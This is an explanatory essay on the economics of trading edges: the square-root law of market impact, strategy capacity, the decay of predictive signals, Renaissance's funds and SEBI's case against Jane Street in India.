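The fastest firms dominate high-frequency trading, but the business is small compared with the markets it serves. In Sweden, Baron and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' monthly revenue never exceeded about 0.43 kronor per 10,000 kronor of other people's trading. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) reports that all high-frequency traders together made a little over $23 million in August 2010 in the futures contract on the main American share index.

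High-frequency traders did about 30 percent of the trading in Swedish shares. But the 16 firms' combined revenue from the 25 companies was only about 166,000 kronor a day in early 2010, and it rose by about 23,000 kronor a day each year. On that trend, it would have reached about 270,000 kronor a day by the end of 2014. The most valuable of the 25 companies, the clothing chain H&M, was worth 476 billion kronor. At that rate, the 16 firms would have had to save all their revenue from these shares for about 7,000 years to buy it.

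Their returns on capital were nevertheless very high. Baron and colleagues examined the public accounts of five high-frequency firms, including Virtu, and found yearly trading revenue of 60 to 237 percent of capital and profit margins of 27 to 65 percent. Even a firm with the lowest revenue and margin in these ranges would grow by about 16 percent a year if it could reinvest all its profits on the same terms.

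Virtu's revenue grew by only 8 percent in 2013 and 9 percent in 2014. Virtu said that its revenue depended mainly on how much other people traded, and that its strategies put very little capital at risk. More capital would not have brought it more customers.

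## How trading moves prices and caps the profit from an edge

A market maker like Virtu can grow only as fast as its customers trade. Someone who trades on her own forecasts needs no customers, but her orders limit her, because buying a share pushes its price up and selling pushes it down. This effect, called market impact, is negligible for someone buying a hundred shares. For large investors it is the main cost of trading, according to Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023) in *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact*.

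### Splitting a large order

Suppose a fund wants to buy $10 million worth of a share that trades $1 billion a day. It cannot buy the full amount at the best price, because sellers offer far less than $10 million worth at that price. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper et al., 2025) reports that for the most heavily traded shares in Tokyo, the amount on offer at the best price is typically about one ten-thousandth of a day's trading. At that ratio, the fund could buy about $100,000 worth at the best price and would have to pay higher and higher prices for the rest.

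The fund's computers therefore divide the order into pieces and buy them one at a time, waiting for new offers between purchases. In the Tokyo data, orders of up to 1 percent of a day's volume typically had about ten pieces. The smallest orders took around three minutes, and orders as large as 10 percent of the day's volume took about an hour and a half. The price still rises on average while the fund is buying.

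### The square-root law

Researchers have found that the average rise follows a simple formula:

$$\text{impact} = Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}.$$

Here $Q$ is the order size, $V$ is the total daily trading volume, $\sigma$ is the share's daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily price changes) and $Y$ is a constant near one. If $\sigma$ is 2 percent and $Y$ is 0.84, the $10 million order moves the price by $0.84 \times 2\% \times \sqrt{0.01}$, or about 0.17 percent.

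An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Small orders are therefore expensive for their size, since an order a hundred times smaller still moves the price a tenth as far. The formula does not include the time taken, and Maitrier and colleagues confirm that orders of the same size have about the same average impact whether the trader completes them quickly or slowly, provided her trades are not too large a share of the market's trading. Trading slowly therefore saves her little, and if her forecast is about the next hour, waiting uses up her edge.

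The best evidence comes from Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024). The Tokyo Stock Exchange gave them records that identified the trading account behind every order from January 2012 to November 2019. They treated consecutive purchases, or consecutive sales, by the same trader as one large order. The exchange reassigned account numbers in 2015, so they analysed the periods before and after separately. This gave them 2,299 samples of heavily traded shares.

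If impact is proportional to $Q^\delta$, the square-root law requires $\delta$ to be 0.5. The average across the samples was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Sato and Kanazawa then simulated a market in which the exponent was exactly 0.5. Their method again gave an average of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so measurement error accounts for nearly all of the departure from 0.5. The exponent is evidently much better established than the constant of proportionality. For the 1,293 most active traders taken individually, the exponent averaged 0.493, but the constant averaged 1.50, compared with 0.84 across the samples.

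Similar results come from other markets. Hey and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.48 from about 190,000 futures orders that the hedge fund firm Capital Fund Management placed between 2012 and 2022. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) tested the law on Apple shares over 178 trading days. The public data it used do not identify traders, so Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged together by looking for runs of at least a minute in which buying or selling clearly dominated. The first 20 days yielded 1,012 of these reconstructed orders, with an exponent of 0.50 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66. This range rules out impact in direct proportion to size but does not fix the exponent precisely. The constant was 0.69. Each run probably mixes several people's trades, which inflates the constant, so Vasaikar also gives a corrected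 value of 0.34.

### Mechanics or information?

Economists have traditionally explained market impact by what the buyer might know. Sellers cannot tell whether she has heard good news, so they raise their prices in case she has. A rival, mechanical explanation is that, whatever she knows, she uses up the offers near the current price and then has to buy from people who will sell only at a higher one.

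Maitrier and colleagues, who favour the mechanical explanation, found that the law holds even for single purchases. The impact of one purchase grows with the square root of its size, then fades in inverse proportion to the square root of the time since. If a trader keeps buying, the combined impact also grows with the square root of the total bought, so a hundred equal purchases move the price roughly ten times as far as one. Purchases too small to exhaust the best offer left the price unchanged at first but later raised it in the same way. The researchers suggest that the market makers who sold the shares pass the position among themselves until the price has moved far enough to attract someone who really wants to sell.

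In their main test, they kept every trade as it happened but assigned the trades to traders at random, then built artificial large orders from the result. Nobody had planned these orders, yet they had the same impact as the real ones. This is strong evidence against theories in which other traders recognise that a particular informed buyer is trading, but weaker evidence against information-based explanations in general. Trades are anonymous, so sellers who raised their prices a little after every purchase, in case the buyer knew something, would produce the same result.

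In *Diffusive in plain sight*, Bonart (2026) derives the law from the fact that price changes are almost impossible to predict from past ones. Bonart defines a trader's impact as the difference between the actual price and the price if she had stayed out of the market. Changes in both prices should be unpredictable, because competing traders quickly exploit any predictable pattern. If her orders are also unrelated to where the price was going anyway, her successive impacts must be uncorrelated. The variances of uncorrelated changes add up, so the variance of her total impact grows in proportion to the number of her trades, and its typical size grows with the square root of that number. If she trades on good short-term forecasts, however, Bonart expects her impact to grow more nearly in proportion to the size of her orders.

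In October 2026, Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth of Capital Fund Management objected in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* that the argument gives the typical size of a price fluctuation, while the law describes the average price move in the direction of the order. For comparison, a gambler who bets on fair coin tosses usually ends up some way ahead or behind, but her average gain is zero. They argue that for the typical fluctuation to become an average move, the market would have to detect from anonymous trades when each trader's order began. They also describe a model market that satisfies most of Bonart's assumptions, in which the impact of an isolated order grows as roughly the 3/4 power of its size.

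Bonart's argument is about people who trade continually, so on one reading, an order placed long after a trader's previous one should not follow the law. Bouchaud and colleagues say their firm's data do not seem to fit this prediction, though they are re-examining the data.

Bouchaud and colleagues prefer an argument based on trading volume. Suppose $M$ equal orders make up a day's trading, and each independently moves the price up or down by $\sigma(1/M)^\delta$. Their combined variance is $\sigma^2M^{1-2\delta}$. If $\delta$ were 1, the orders would account for less of the day's volatility as their number grew, and if it were 0, they would account for more than all of it. Only when $\delta$ is one half do they contribute the same share however many orders there are. But Bouchaud and colleagues admit that they cannot explain why the share should stay the same. *The Subtle Interplay between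 Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) likewise reports no consensus on what causes the square-root law.

### The best order size

A trader can use the law without knowing its cause. Suppose she expects a share to rise by a fraction $a$, which is her edge, and that her order's full impact raises the price she pays for every share in it. Her expected profit is

$$\text{profit} = Q\left(a - Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}\right).$$

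The first part grows in proportion to the order, while the cost of impact grows as its 3/2 power and eventually overtakes it. Profit is highest where its slope, $a - \tfrac{3}{2}Y\sigma\sqrt{Q/V}$, is zero. At that point impact equals two thirds of the edge, and the best order and its profit are

$$Q^* = V\left(\frac{2a}{3Y\sigma}\right)^2, \qquad \text{profit}^* = \frac{aQ^*}{3} = \frac{4}{27}\,\frac{Va^3}{Y^2\sigma^2}.$$

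The table applies this to a 0.1 percent edge in the same share, with 2 percent volatility, $1 billion of daily volume and a constant of 0.84.

| Order | Impact | Expected gain before impact | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.017% | $100 | $83 |
| $500,000 | 0.038% | $500 | $312 |
| $1.6 million (best) | 0.067% | $1,575 | $525 |
| $3.5 million | 0.100% | $3,543 | $0 |
| $10 million | 0.168% | $10,000 | −$6,800 |

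A trader who correctly predicts the average movement of a share with $1 billion of daily trading can expect to make at most $525 from the prediction.

Doubling the edge to 0.2 percent makes the best order four times as large and each dollar in it twice as profitable, so profit rises eightfold, to about $4,200. Under the Kelly criterion, doubling a small edge only quadruples the growth rate, so accuracy matters even more when impact limits a trader more than her capital does. Fixed percentage costs also do more harm for the same reason. A commission of 0.02 percent would reduce her original 0.1 percent edge by a fifth but her profit by almost half.

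The assumption that every share costs the full impact is crude. If the price climbs along a square-root curve while she buys, she pays only two thirds of the final impact on average. Her best order would then be $3.5 million and would earn about $1,180. But she also has to sell the shares, and if selling costs her as much as buying, her best order falls to $0.9 million and the profit to about $295. In both cases, doubling the edge still multiplies the profit by eight.

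If Bonart is right that impact becomes proportional to order size for well-informed traders, such a trader would maximize her profit by giving up half her edge in impact instead of two thirds, and doubling the edge would multiply her profit by four. She would still earn less if she traded more than the best order size.

As with Kelly betting, trading too much is worse than trading too little. An order 2.25 times the best size earns nothing, and anything larger loses money. The constant is easily uncertain enough to cause such a loss. Suppose a trader in this share believes the constant is 0.34, Vasaikar's lower figure for Apple, when it is really 0.69. She places an order of $9.6 million and expects to make $3,200, but on average she loses $3,400, even though her forecast is right. Hey and colleagues find the same asymmetry when traders misjudge the shape of the curve or how quickly impact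 fades. Traders who overestimate the cost of trading make less profit, but those who underestimate it can lose money.

### From exponential growth to a fixed income

Suppose the trader finds one such opportunity every day in each of 100 similar shares, divides her money equally among them and sells the next day. She does not borrow, and she keeps any money she can't use in cash. The table leaves out luck and assumes she withdraws her profit each day.

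| Capital | Expected profit per year | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.24 million | 24% |
| $10 million | $2.1 million | 21% |
| $50 million | $7.9 million | 16% |
| $157 million | $13.2 million | 8.4% |
| $1 billion | $13.2 million | 1.3% |

A strategy's capacity is the amount of money beyond which investing more adds no profit. This strategy's capacity is $157 million. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) points out that capacity would be unlimited if all trading costs were a fixed percentage of the amount traded. Capacity is finite because price impact makes each additional dollar more expensive to trade than the last.

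If she starts with $1 million and reinvests everything, she reaches capacity after about 28 years. Without price impact, she would have had $1.27 billion by then, roughly eight times what she has. From then on, her profit is $13.2 million a year no matter how rich she is. Another 28 years bring her to about $530 million, whereas without price impact she would have had $1.6 trillion.

Borrowing would get her to capacity sooner, but it would not raise the limit, because an order of a given size moves the price by the same amount whether she pays for it with her own money or borrowed money. To earn more, she has to improve her forecasts or find new things to forecast. She has no reason to keep more than $157 million in the strategy. Renaissance limited Medallion's size for the same reason, according to Fortune's obituary of Simons (2024).

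Impact also reduces the best position size before a trader reaches capacity. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025) studies a strategy for trading gold futures and subtracts impact from its growth rate, in addition to the usual deduction for volatility. Growth is therefore highest at a smaller position than the Kelly formula alone would give. Bonart warns that if the market has adapted to a trader's usual behaviour, the costs measured while trading small may be a poor guide to the costs after a large increase in capital.

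### Why slower strategies hold more money

A trader who holds her positions longer pays for impact less often and can expect larger price movements. Suppose one forecaster predicts a share's price a day ahead and another predicts it 25 days ahead, both with an information coefficient of 0.05. Volatility over 25 days is about five times daily volatility, or 10 percent, so the second forecaster's edge is 0.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the first. The formula for the best order gives these results for a single share.

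| | One-day forecast | 25-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Edge per bet | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Best position | $1.6 million | $39 million |
| Expected profit per bet | $525 | $66,000 |
| Bets per year | 252 | 10 |
| Expected profit per year | $132,000 | $660,000 |
| Return on the position per year | 8.4% | 1.7% |

The slower strategy can use 25 times as much money and earns five times as much in total, but its rate of return is a fifth as high. Its breadth is a twenty-fifth as large, so by Grinold's law its ratio of return to risk is also a fifth as high. The fast strategy suits a small investor who wants to grow quickly, but a pension fund with billions to invest has to use the slow one.

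This comparison assumes that the second forecaster predicts 25 days ahead as well as the first predicts one day ahead. Usually she can't, and a modest loss of skill cuts profit sharply because profit depends on the cube of the edge. If her information coefficient is below about 0.029 instead of 0.05, the slower strategy earns less than the faster one in total as well as per dollar.

### How investors' money uses up skill

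Most fund managers, unlike Medallion's, do not turn money away. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), by Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, models what happens when investors can put as much as they like into a fund. Managers in the model differ in skill, which investors estimate from past returns. The larger a fund is, the harder it is for its manager to beat the market. Investors keep adding money until they expect the fund only to match the market after fees.

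Suppose the trader with 100 shares can earn her $13.2 million on top of the market return, and she opens a fund that charges 1 percent a year. Investors will add money until the fund holds $1.32 billion. She trades $157 million of it herself and puts the rest in a market index fund. Her $13.2 million is then 1 percent of the total, the same as the fee, so the investors earn the market return and she earns $13.2 million a year.

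In this model, a manager whose investors only match the market may still be highly skilled, and her past success does not predict that new investors will do well. Her skill shows up in the total amount she earns rather than in her investors' percentage return. Someone who wants to compound a small edge therefore has to own it, because competition among investors removes the advantage of investing in someone else's edge.

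### Renaissance's funds for outside investors

Renaissance has run both fast and slow strategies for two decades. In 2005, the year it removed the last outside investors from Medallion, it opened the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) for them. Simons said RIEF could in theory manage as much as $100 billion (Teitelbaum, 2007, *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets*). Medallion, which then had about $6 billion, replaced its holdings dozens of times a year, while RIEF kept its positions for months or longer.

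According to Renaissance Technologies' *Form ADV* (2020), a required SEC filing, RIEF trades shares listed on American exchanges and owns more than it sells short. Its fees are at most 1.5 percent of assets and 10 percent of profits, far below Medallion's. A newer fund, Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha (RIDA), trades shares worldwide as well as futures.

RIEF attracted $25.6 billion by September 2007, but none of its reported figures came near $100 billion. It lost 0.2 percent in 2007, and investors withdrew $4 billion, according to Institutional Investor's *3 James Simons* (2008). By August 2009, after the financial crisis, it had shrunk to $5.1 billion. It recovered to nearly $36 billion by the beginning of 2020.

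The outside funds lost heavily that year. RIEF lost 19 percent, according to letters to investors seen by BNN Bloomberg (2021). On $36 billion, that is almost $7 billion. RIDA had lost about 34 percent by 25 December, according to an HSBC list reported by Institutional Investor, while one of Medallion's investors said that Medallion had gained 76 percent. Between December and February, clients withdrew or asked to withdraw a net $5.4 billion from Renaissance's three public funds. By late 2025, RIEF had shrunk to just under $20 billion.

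| Period | RIEF | RIDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −19% | −34% (to 25 December) |
| 2024 | +22.7% | +15.6% |
| January to October 2025 | −7.5% | −10.3% |
| January to October 2026 | +12.3% | +22.4% |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Institutional Investor (2025), which reported that both funds lost more than 14 percent in October 2025. Those for 2026 come from Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. The results were respectable in some years and poor in others.

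Berk and Green's model predicts withdrawals after bad years, but investors who merely chase recent returns would also withdraw. Investors' doubts seem to have limited RIEF's size long before market impact did. Renaissance nonetheless warns that some of the two funds' large holdings "can be difficult to exit quickly without affecting their prices."

Other differences between RIEF and Medallion confound the comparison. RIEF aims to beat the American share index with less volatility, and it gains or loses partly with the market. Its expected long-term leverage is about 2.5 to 1, lower than Medallion's. Renaissance might also keep its best signals for Medallion, which its employees own.

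Even so, the difference is too large for capacity alone to explain. If Renaissance could forecast months ahead as well as it forecasts days ahead, its slower fund, RIEF, should have a lower rate of return than Medallion but a larger total profit. RIEF does not appear to make more in total. Its 22.7 percent gain in 2024, its best year since 2011, was about $4.5 billion on $20 billion, and much of that came from owning shares while the whole market rose. Medallion makes about $6.6 billion in an average year on half the money. The most likely reason is that Renaissance's forecasts, like the weather service's, become much less accurate the further ahead they go.

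## How edges wear out and how others respond

The trader with 100 shares needed 28 years to reach capacity, assuming her edge stayed at 0.1 percent. If her edge instead shrinks by 5 percent a year, the most she can earn falls by 14 percent a year, because it is proportional to the cube of her edge. After 28 years, that maximum has fallen from $13.2 million a year to about $180,000.

Edges shrink because other people react to them. Rivals copy a profitable method or discover it independently, people who lose money to a skilled trader stop trading with her, and exchanges and governments change the rules.

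### Imitation

Imitation is easiest to measure when a professor publishes a predictor of share returns. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 such predictors from 80 studies. One is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. For each predictor, they simulated buying the 20% of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the 20% with the lowest.

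In the years covered by the original studies, these portfolios earned an average of 0.58 percent a month. Returns were 26 percent below that average between the end of a study's data and its publication, typically almost five years, and 58 percent below it after publication.

The first drop came before publication, and luck in the original result can account for at most that much, since some traders will have seen early drafts. The remaining 32 percentage points are therefore a minimum estimate of the effect of publication. If the returns had been a reward for taking risk, publicity should not have changed them. Returns also fell further for predictors that worked in shares that are cheap to trade, and short sellers became more active in shares with sell signals from the published predictors.

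For a trader limited by her own market impact, maximum profit is proportional to the cube of her edge. If the edge falls by 58 percent, the remaining 42 percent cubed is about 7 percent, so she loses about 93 percent of her maximum profit.

*What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) examined about 200 published predictors and found weaker results than earlier work. Up to 2005, the median portfolio earned 0.48 percent a month. From 2006 it earned 0.19 percent, and only 0.07 percent among the 3,000 or so largest companies, before trading costs. Among these companies, returns differed between predictors almost exactly as much as they would by chance if none of the predictors worked. The best predictor earned 0.66 percent a month there, or 0.06 percent after correcting for luck.

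Chen and Welch attribute the fall in returns only partly to publication. Computerised trading and narrower spreads also made it cheaper to exploit any pattern, which they think reduced returns even on unpublished predictors. McLean and Pontiff still found an effect of publication after allowing for a general downward trend, so both explanations are probably right.

Combining many weak signals does not help much if all of them are public. Chen and Welch cite earlier work in which combinations of published predictors earned 2.5 to 3.8 percent a month before costs up to 2005, and between zero and 0.2 percent a month after costs since then. Combining signals multiplies their average edge, which in this case had fallen to about zero.

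Even if a firm publishes nothing, its strategies can leak when employees leave. In April 2024, Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund Millennium, for allegedly taking a secret strategy. A court hearing revealed that the strategy involved Indian options and had earned $1 billion in 2023, according to Claims Journal (2024). Jane Street said its profits from the strategy halved in March, after the two men joined Millennium. One of them said they had made only about $4 million there by mid-April and could not possibly have cost Jane Street the $150 million it claimed, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. The defendants' lawyers later argued that Jane Street's Indian options team had record results in the months after the traders left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024). The firms settled in December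 2024 without disclosing the terms, so outsiders don't know how much damage, if any, imitation did.

### Crowding

Traders who use the same signals also own the same shares. McLean and Pontiff found that after publication, a predictor's portfolio moved more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of unpublished predictors. Presumably the same funds had started trading on all the published predictors. When one of these funds has to sell in a hurry, the others lose money too.

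This happened in August 2007, when some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds in history lost between 5 and 30 percent within days. Funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had to infer what happened. They simulated portfolios based on five well-known ways of valuing shares, and a simple market-making strategy, then looked for the moments when both lost money unusually fast.

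In Khandani and Lo's reconstruction, funds reduced their positions throughout July. They sold in a short burst from 10:45 to 11:30 am on 1 August, and for longer on 6 August, from the market open until 1 pm. From 8 August, market makers withdrew some of their capital, which left fewer buyers for what the funds still had to sell. Khandani and Lo call these conclusions conjectures because they never saw any fund's trades. But Simons gave a similar account that month, when he wrote to investors in Renaissance's outside fund that other funds undoubtedly shared some of Renaissance's signals and were selling.

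Leverage spreads losses from one fund to another. If a fund holds positions worth five times its capital and another fund's selling causes a 2 percent loss on them, it loses 10 percent of its capital. To bring its leverage back to five, it must close about a tenth of its positions, and closing them hurts the next fund. Prices recovered sharply on 10 August, but Khandani and Lo note that funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the rebound. Medallion kept enough of its positions to recover from a loss of about a fifth.

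David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, said at the time that his firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a bell curve, even one move that large would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe. Goldman had evidently estimated its risk from periods when its rivals were not all selling the same assets.

Quantitative share funds had another bad spell in the summer of 2025, when many lost a little money week after week without any dramatic news. Crowding was a popular explanation, but the cause of a slow decline is harder to identify than the cause of a crash. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) points out that chance and changes in volatility, trading costs or the reward for risk can all reduce a strategy's returns in the same way.

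### Exclusion

A casino can see who is winning and refuse their bets. Thorp worked out in the early 1960s that a blackjack player who keeps track of the cards already dealt can tell when the remaining ones favour her. She bets little until they do, and then bets a lot. After he explained the method in *Beat the Dealer* (1962), casinos barred players they suspected of counting cards. They also shuffled more often, and dealt from several decks at once so that each card dealt changed the odds less. Counters who followed Kelly's rule were easier to catch, because they raised their bets exactly when the odds improved.

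Dealers in financial markets can drive away a skilled customer without banning her, by quoting her worse prices. Suppose a dealer offers to buy or sell a share at half a cent either side of its fair value. After most customers trade, the price is as likely to rise as to fall, and the dealer makes half a cent a share on average. After one particular customer trades, the price moves 0.8 cents in her favour on average, and the dealer loses 0.3 cents a share. Once the dealer notices this, it can quote her prices one cent either side of fair value. Her edge is so small that the extra half cent leaves her no reason to trade.

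Orders on most exchanges are anonymous, which protects skilled traders from this treatment. Market makers there have to offer everyone the same price, so they charge everyone a little more to recover their losses to well-informed traders. American market makers also pay stockbrokers to send them small investors' orders directly, because few of those investors know anything the market maker doesn't.

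### Changing the rules

A limit on leverage reduces the return from a small edge even if the forecasts remain just as accurate. Peter Brown told the US Senate in 2014 that without leverage Renaissance's models "produce modest returns with very low volatility", Institutional Investor reported. Medallion's basket options avoided the usual American limit of 2 to 1. At that limit, positions that earn 13 percent a year would return about 26 percent on capital before interest, compared with 66 percent at 5 to 1.

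But Medallion's total profit need not have fallen under a leverage limit, which does the most harm to traders who have not yet built up much capital. Its owners were withdrawing billions of dollars a year and could have left enough in the fund to hold the same positions with less borrowing.

Other rules are meant to reduce the advantage of speed. The American exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. During that delay, it updates the prices of certain waiting orders, so a fast trader cannot reach them while they are out of date. Delaying everything equally would not be enough, because the fastest firm would still arrive first.

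The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim went further in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), proposing to replace continuous trading with frequent auctions, perhaps one every tenth of a second. Orders that arrive between two auctions would count as simultaneous and trade at a single price. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would then benefit only if news broke in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, or about one time in 10,000. Otherwise, firms would have to compete by offering a better price. This would remove most of the profit from speed races but would have little effect on a trader who can forecast prices over the next hour.

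### Jane Street in India

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), began to examine Jane Street's trades after reading press reports about the firm's lawsuit over its secret strategy. On 3 July 2025, SEBI barred the firm from Indian markets for allegedly manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares.

The order appears in full in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). Its main example is 17 January 2024, when options on the index expired. Trading in those options that day was 353 times as large as trading in the underlying shares. During the morning, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth (about $520 million) of the bank shares and futures on them, which SEBI says held up the index. At the same time, it used options to place a bet 7.3 times as large as those purchases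 that the index would fall. It then sold the shares and futures at a loss, but made about 7.35 billion rupees (nearly $90 million) on the options.

Market impact normally costs a trader money, but in the scheme SEBI describes it is a source of profit, because the trader pushes prices in a small market to benefit a larger position in another. The square-root law gives a rough estimate of the amounts. Jane Street's purchases made up about 6 percent of the day's trading in the bank shares and their futures. If the shares and futures had a daily volatility of 2 percent, those purchases would have raised prices by about 0.4 percent. Buying and then selling would have cost at most 0.4 billion rupees, and the options would have gained about 1.3 billion when the effect reversed, so the manoeuvre could have earned several times its cost. But on these assumptions, most of the 7.35 billion came from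 a fall in bank shares that Jane Street's trades did not cause.

SEBI's measure of impact is less convincing. It adds up the differences between the price of each Jane Street trade and the price of the trade before it. For ICICI Bank, whose shares cost about 990 rupees, this gives an upward push of 1,653 rupees from Jane Street in one morning and a downward push of 1,659 rupees from everybody else. Much of that must be the price bouncing between offers to buy and offers to sell. The figures suggest that Jane Street was buying aggressively, but they don't measure how far it moved the price.

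Jane Street made 365 billion rupees ($4.3 billion) in India between January 2023 and March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). SEBI called 48.4 billion rupees of the firm's gains unlawful, about 13 percent of that total. Under SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025), its ban on the firm ended once Jane Street deposited the disputed sum, but the firm may not use the trading patterns described in the order, and the exchanges must monitor its positions closely.

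Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares had risen while the firm was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The same article reports that the firm had not resumed trading in India by early October 2026. The firm also argues that earlier surveillance reports found no manipulation, as Kochuveedan (2026) reports in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*. It wants complete records of who was on the other side of its trades to prepare its defence. SEBI calls this an "absurd" amount of data and accuses the firm of delaying the investigation, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). The tribunal heard both sides and reserved its decision about the records on 21 October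 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). It has yet to rule on the alleged manipulation.

Other firms may already be copying the alleged method. In September 2026, SEBI took action against two related Indian firms, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). SEBI says the firms used futures trades to distort the prices of smaller shares and profit from options.

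Published predictors lost their value over years, but Jane Street's Indian business, which had been earning an average of about $160 million a month, stopped almost at once.

### Replacing what wears out

A firm whose edges keep shrinking has to keep finding new ones. Suppose its researchers discover ten signals a year. Each earns $10 million in its first year and 20 percent less in every year after that. The firm makes $100 million in its first year, $336 million in its fifth and $446 million in its tenth. In the long run, its yearly profit approaches

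$$\frac{\text{first-year profit from new signals}}{\text{share lost each year}} = \frac{\$100\text{ million}}{0.2} = \$500\text{ million}.$$

At that point, the new signals only make up for what the old ones lose. If the researchers then stopped work, profit would fall to $164 million within five years and to $54 million within ten.

So a constant rate of discovery eventually produces a constant profit. Once the existing signals have reached capacity, reinvesting money in them won't increase profit further. For profit to keep growing, the firm's research has to compound, so that the firm discovers more each year than it did the year before.

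Research can compound to some extent. Profits pay for more scientists and computers, and data that a firm cleaned for one signal may help it find the next. Renaissance planned to trade currencies and bonds with the code it had written for shares. But the obvious signals run out first, and each new one has to differ from those the firm already uses.

New methods sometimes find profits after older signals have stopped working. According to *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), the daily profits from well-known patterns have essentially vanished since the early 2000s, yet an AI agent still found statistically significant daily returns. This is good evidence that the decay affects particular signals and has not made prices completely unpredictable. The new returns may also fade, since they have now been published and other traders can use AI agents too.

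Medallion is the best evidence that a firm can keep earning high returns for a long time even as its edges decay. Some of its signals wore out, such as one based on the gap between the closing times of options and futures. Yet two decades after its first big gains, the fund was still earning at least 29 percent a year after fees.

A steady percentage return could hide a decline, because a firm with fading edges can keep its return high by shrinking its fund. But Renaissance roughly doubled its limit on Medallion's size in the decade to 2016, so the fund's dollar profit must have grown too.

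Renaissance's edges probably wore out more slowly than most firms' would, because it kept its methods secret, few of its employees left, and after 2005 Medallion had no outside investors to keep informed. We can't tell from Medallion's record how much this secrecy contributed and how much the research did. Secrecy also didn't protect Medallion in August 2007, because other funds had found some of the same signals on their own.

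The doubling also gives a rough idea of how fast the research compounded. If Medallion's returns and leverage stayed about the same, the amount of money it could usefully invest using its signals grew by about 7 percent a year, less than the average return on American shares.

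## When a short forecast horizon is enough

Medallion's owners grew rich without forecasting the distant future. In the late 1960s, economists showed that for some investors, even perfect forecasts of the distant future would not change what they should buy today.

### Investors who need only the next period

Suppose an investor wants to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth in twenty years, as someone following the Kelly criterion does, and can rearrange her holdings every day at no cost. If $R_t$ is her return on day $t$, her final wealth satisfies

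$$\ln W_T = \ln W_0 + \ln(1+R_1) + \ln(1+R_2) + \dots + \ln(1+R_T).$$

An investor's portfolio today affects only today's return, $R_1$, because tomorrow she can put any fraction of her money into any share. She can therefore choose today's portfolio to maximize the expected value of $\ln(1+R_1)$ and deal with each later term on its own day.

Most other investors cannot ignore the future so easily. Suppose someone has a 55 percent chance of winning a bet at even odds. She will then be offered a second even-odds bet, which she has a 70 percent chance of winning if she lost the first and a 50 percent chance if she won it. A Kelly bettor stakes 10 percent of her wealth on the first bet whether or not she knows about the second. A more cautious investor, who minimizes the average of one divided by her wealth, would stake 5.0 percent if the first bet were the only one. She stakes 6.1 percent if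 she knows about the second, because its favorable odds come only after a loss.

The Norwegian economist Jan Mossin worked out in 1968 when an investor can choose as if the next period were the last. According to *Jan Mossin*, a profile by the Norwegian School of Economics, returns in different periods must be independent, and the investor's attitude to risking a given percentage of her wealth must not change as she gets richer. *The Myopic Property in Decision Models* adds that if returns are correlated over time, only an investor with logarithmic utility can do this. Logarithmic utility therefore suits a trader who predicts prices from earlier prices. But even she has to look further ahead if she is unsure of the probabilities and dislikes that uncertainty.

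Jurek and Viceira (2010) explain in *Optimal Value and Growth Tilts in Long-Horizon Portfolios* why an investor who cares only about the average logarithmic return per year has no reason to treat a long investment differently from a short one. That average is the same at every horizon. The ordinary average return per year, however, changes with the horizon when returns are partly predictable. For American shares, it falls from about 5.3 percent at three months to 4.9 percent at 25 years.

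Merton (1969) reached a similar result in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty* for prices that move continuously and unpredictably around a steady trend. The best fraction of wealth to hold in shares stays constant throughout the investor's life. For an investor with logarithmic utility, that fraction is the Kelly position. She also doesn't need to forecast returns to decide how much to spend, because the best amount depends only on her wealth, patience and remaining time. The paper confirmed a theorem by Paul Samuelson, a critic of logarithmic utility.

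### Trading costs make the future matter again

If trading is expensive, today's purchases do affect tomorrow's choices, because the investor has to pay to reverse them. *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* (Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen, 2013) works out what she should do when the cost of a trade grows with the square of its size. Her ideal portfolio, the one she would hold if trading were free, changes daily with her signals. Each day she should trade only part of the way towards a target that mixes today's ideal portfolio with the ones she expects on later days.

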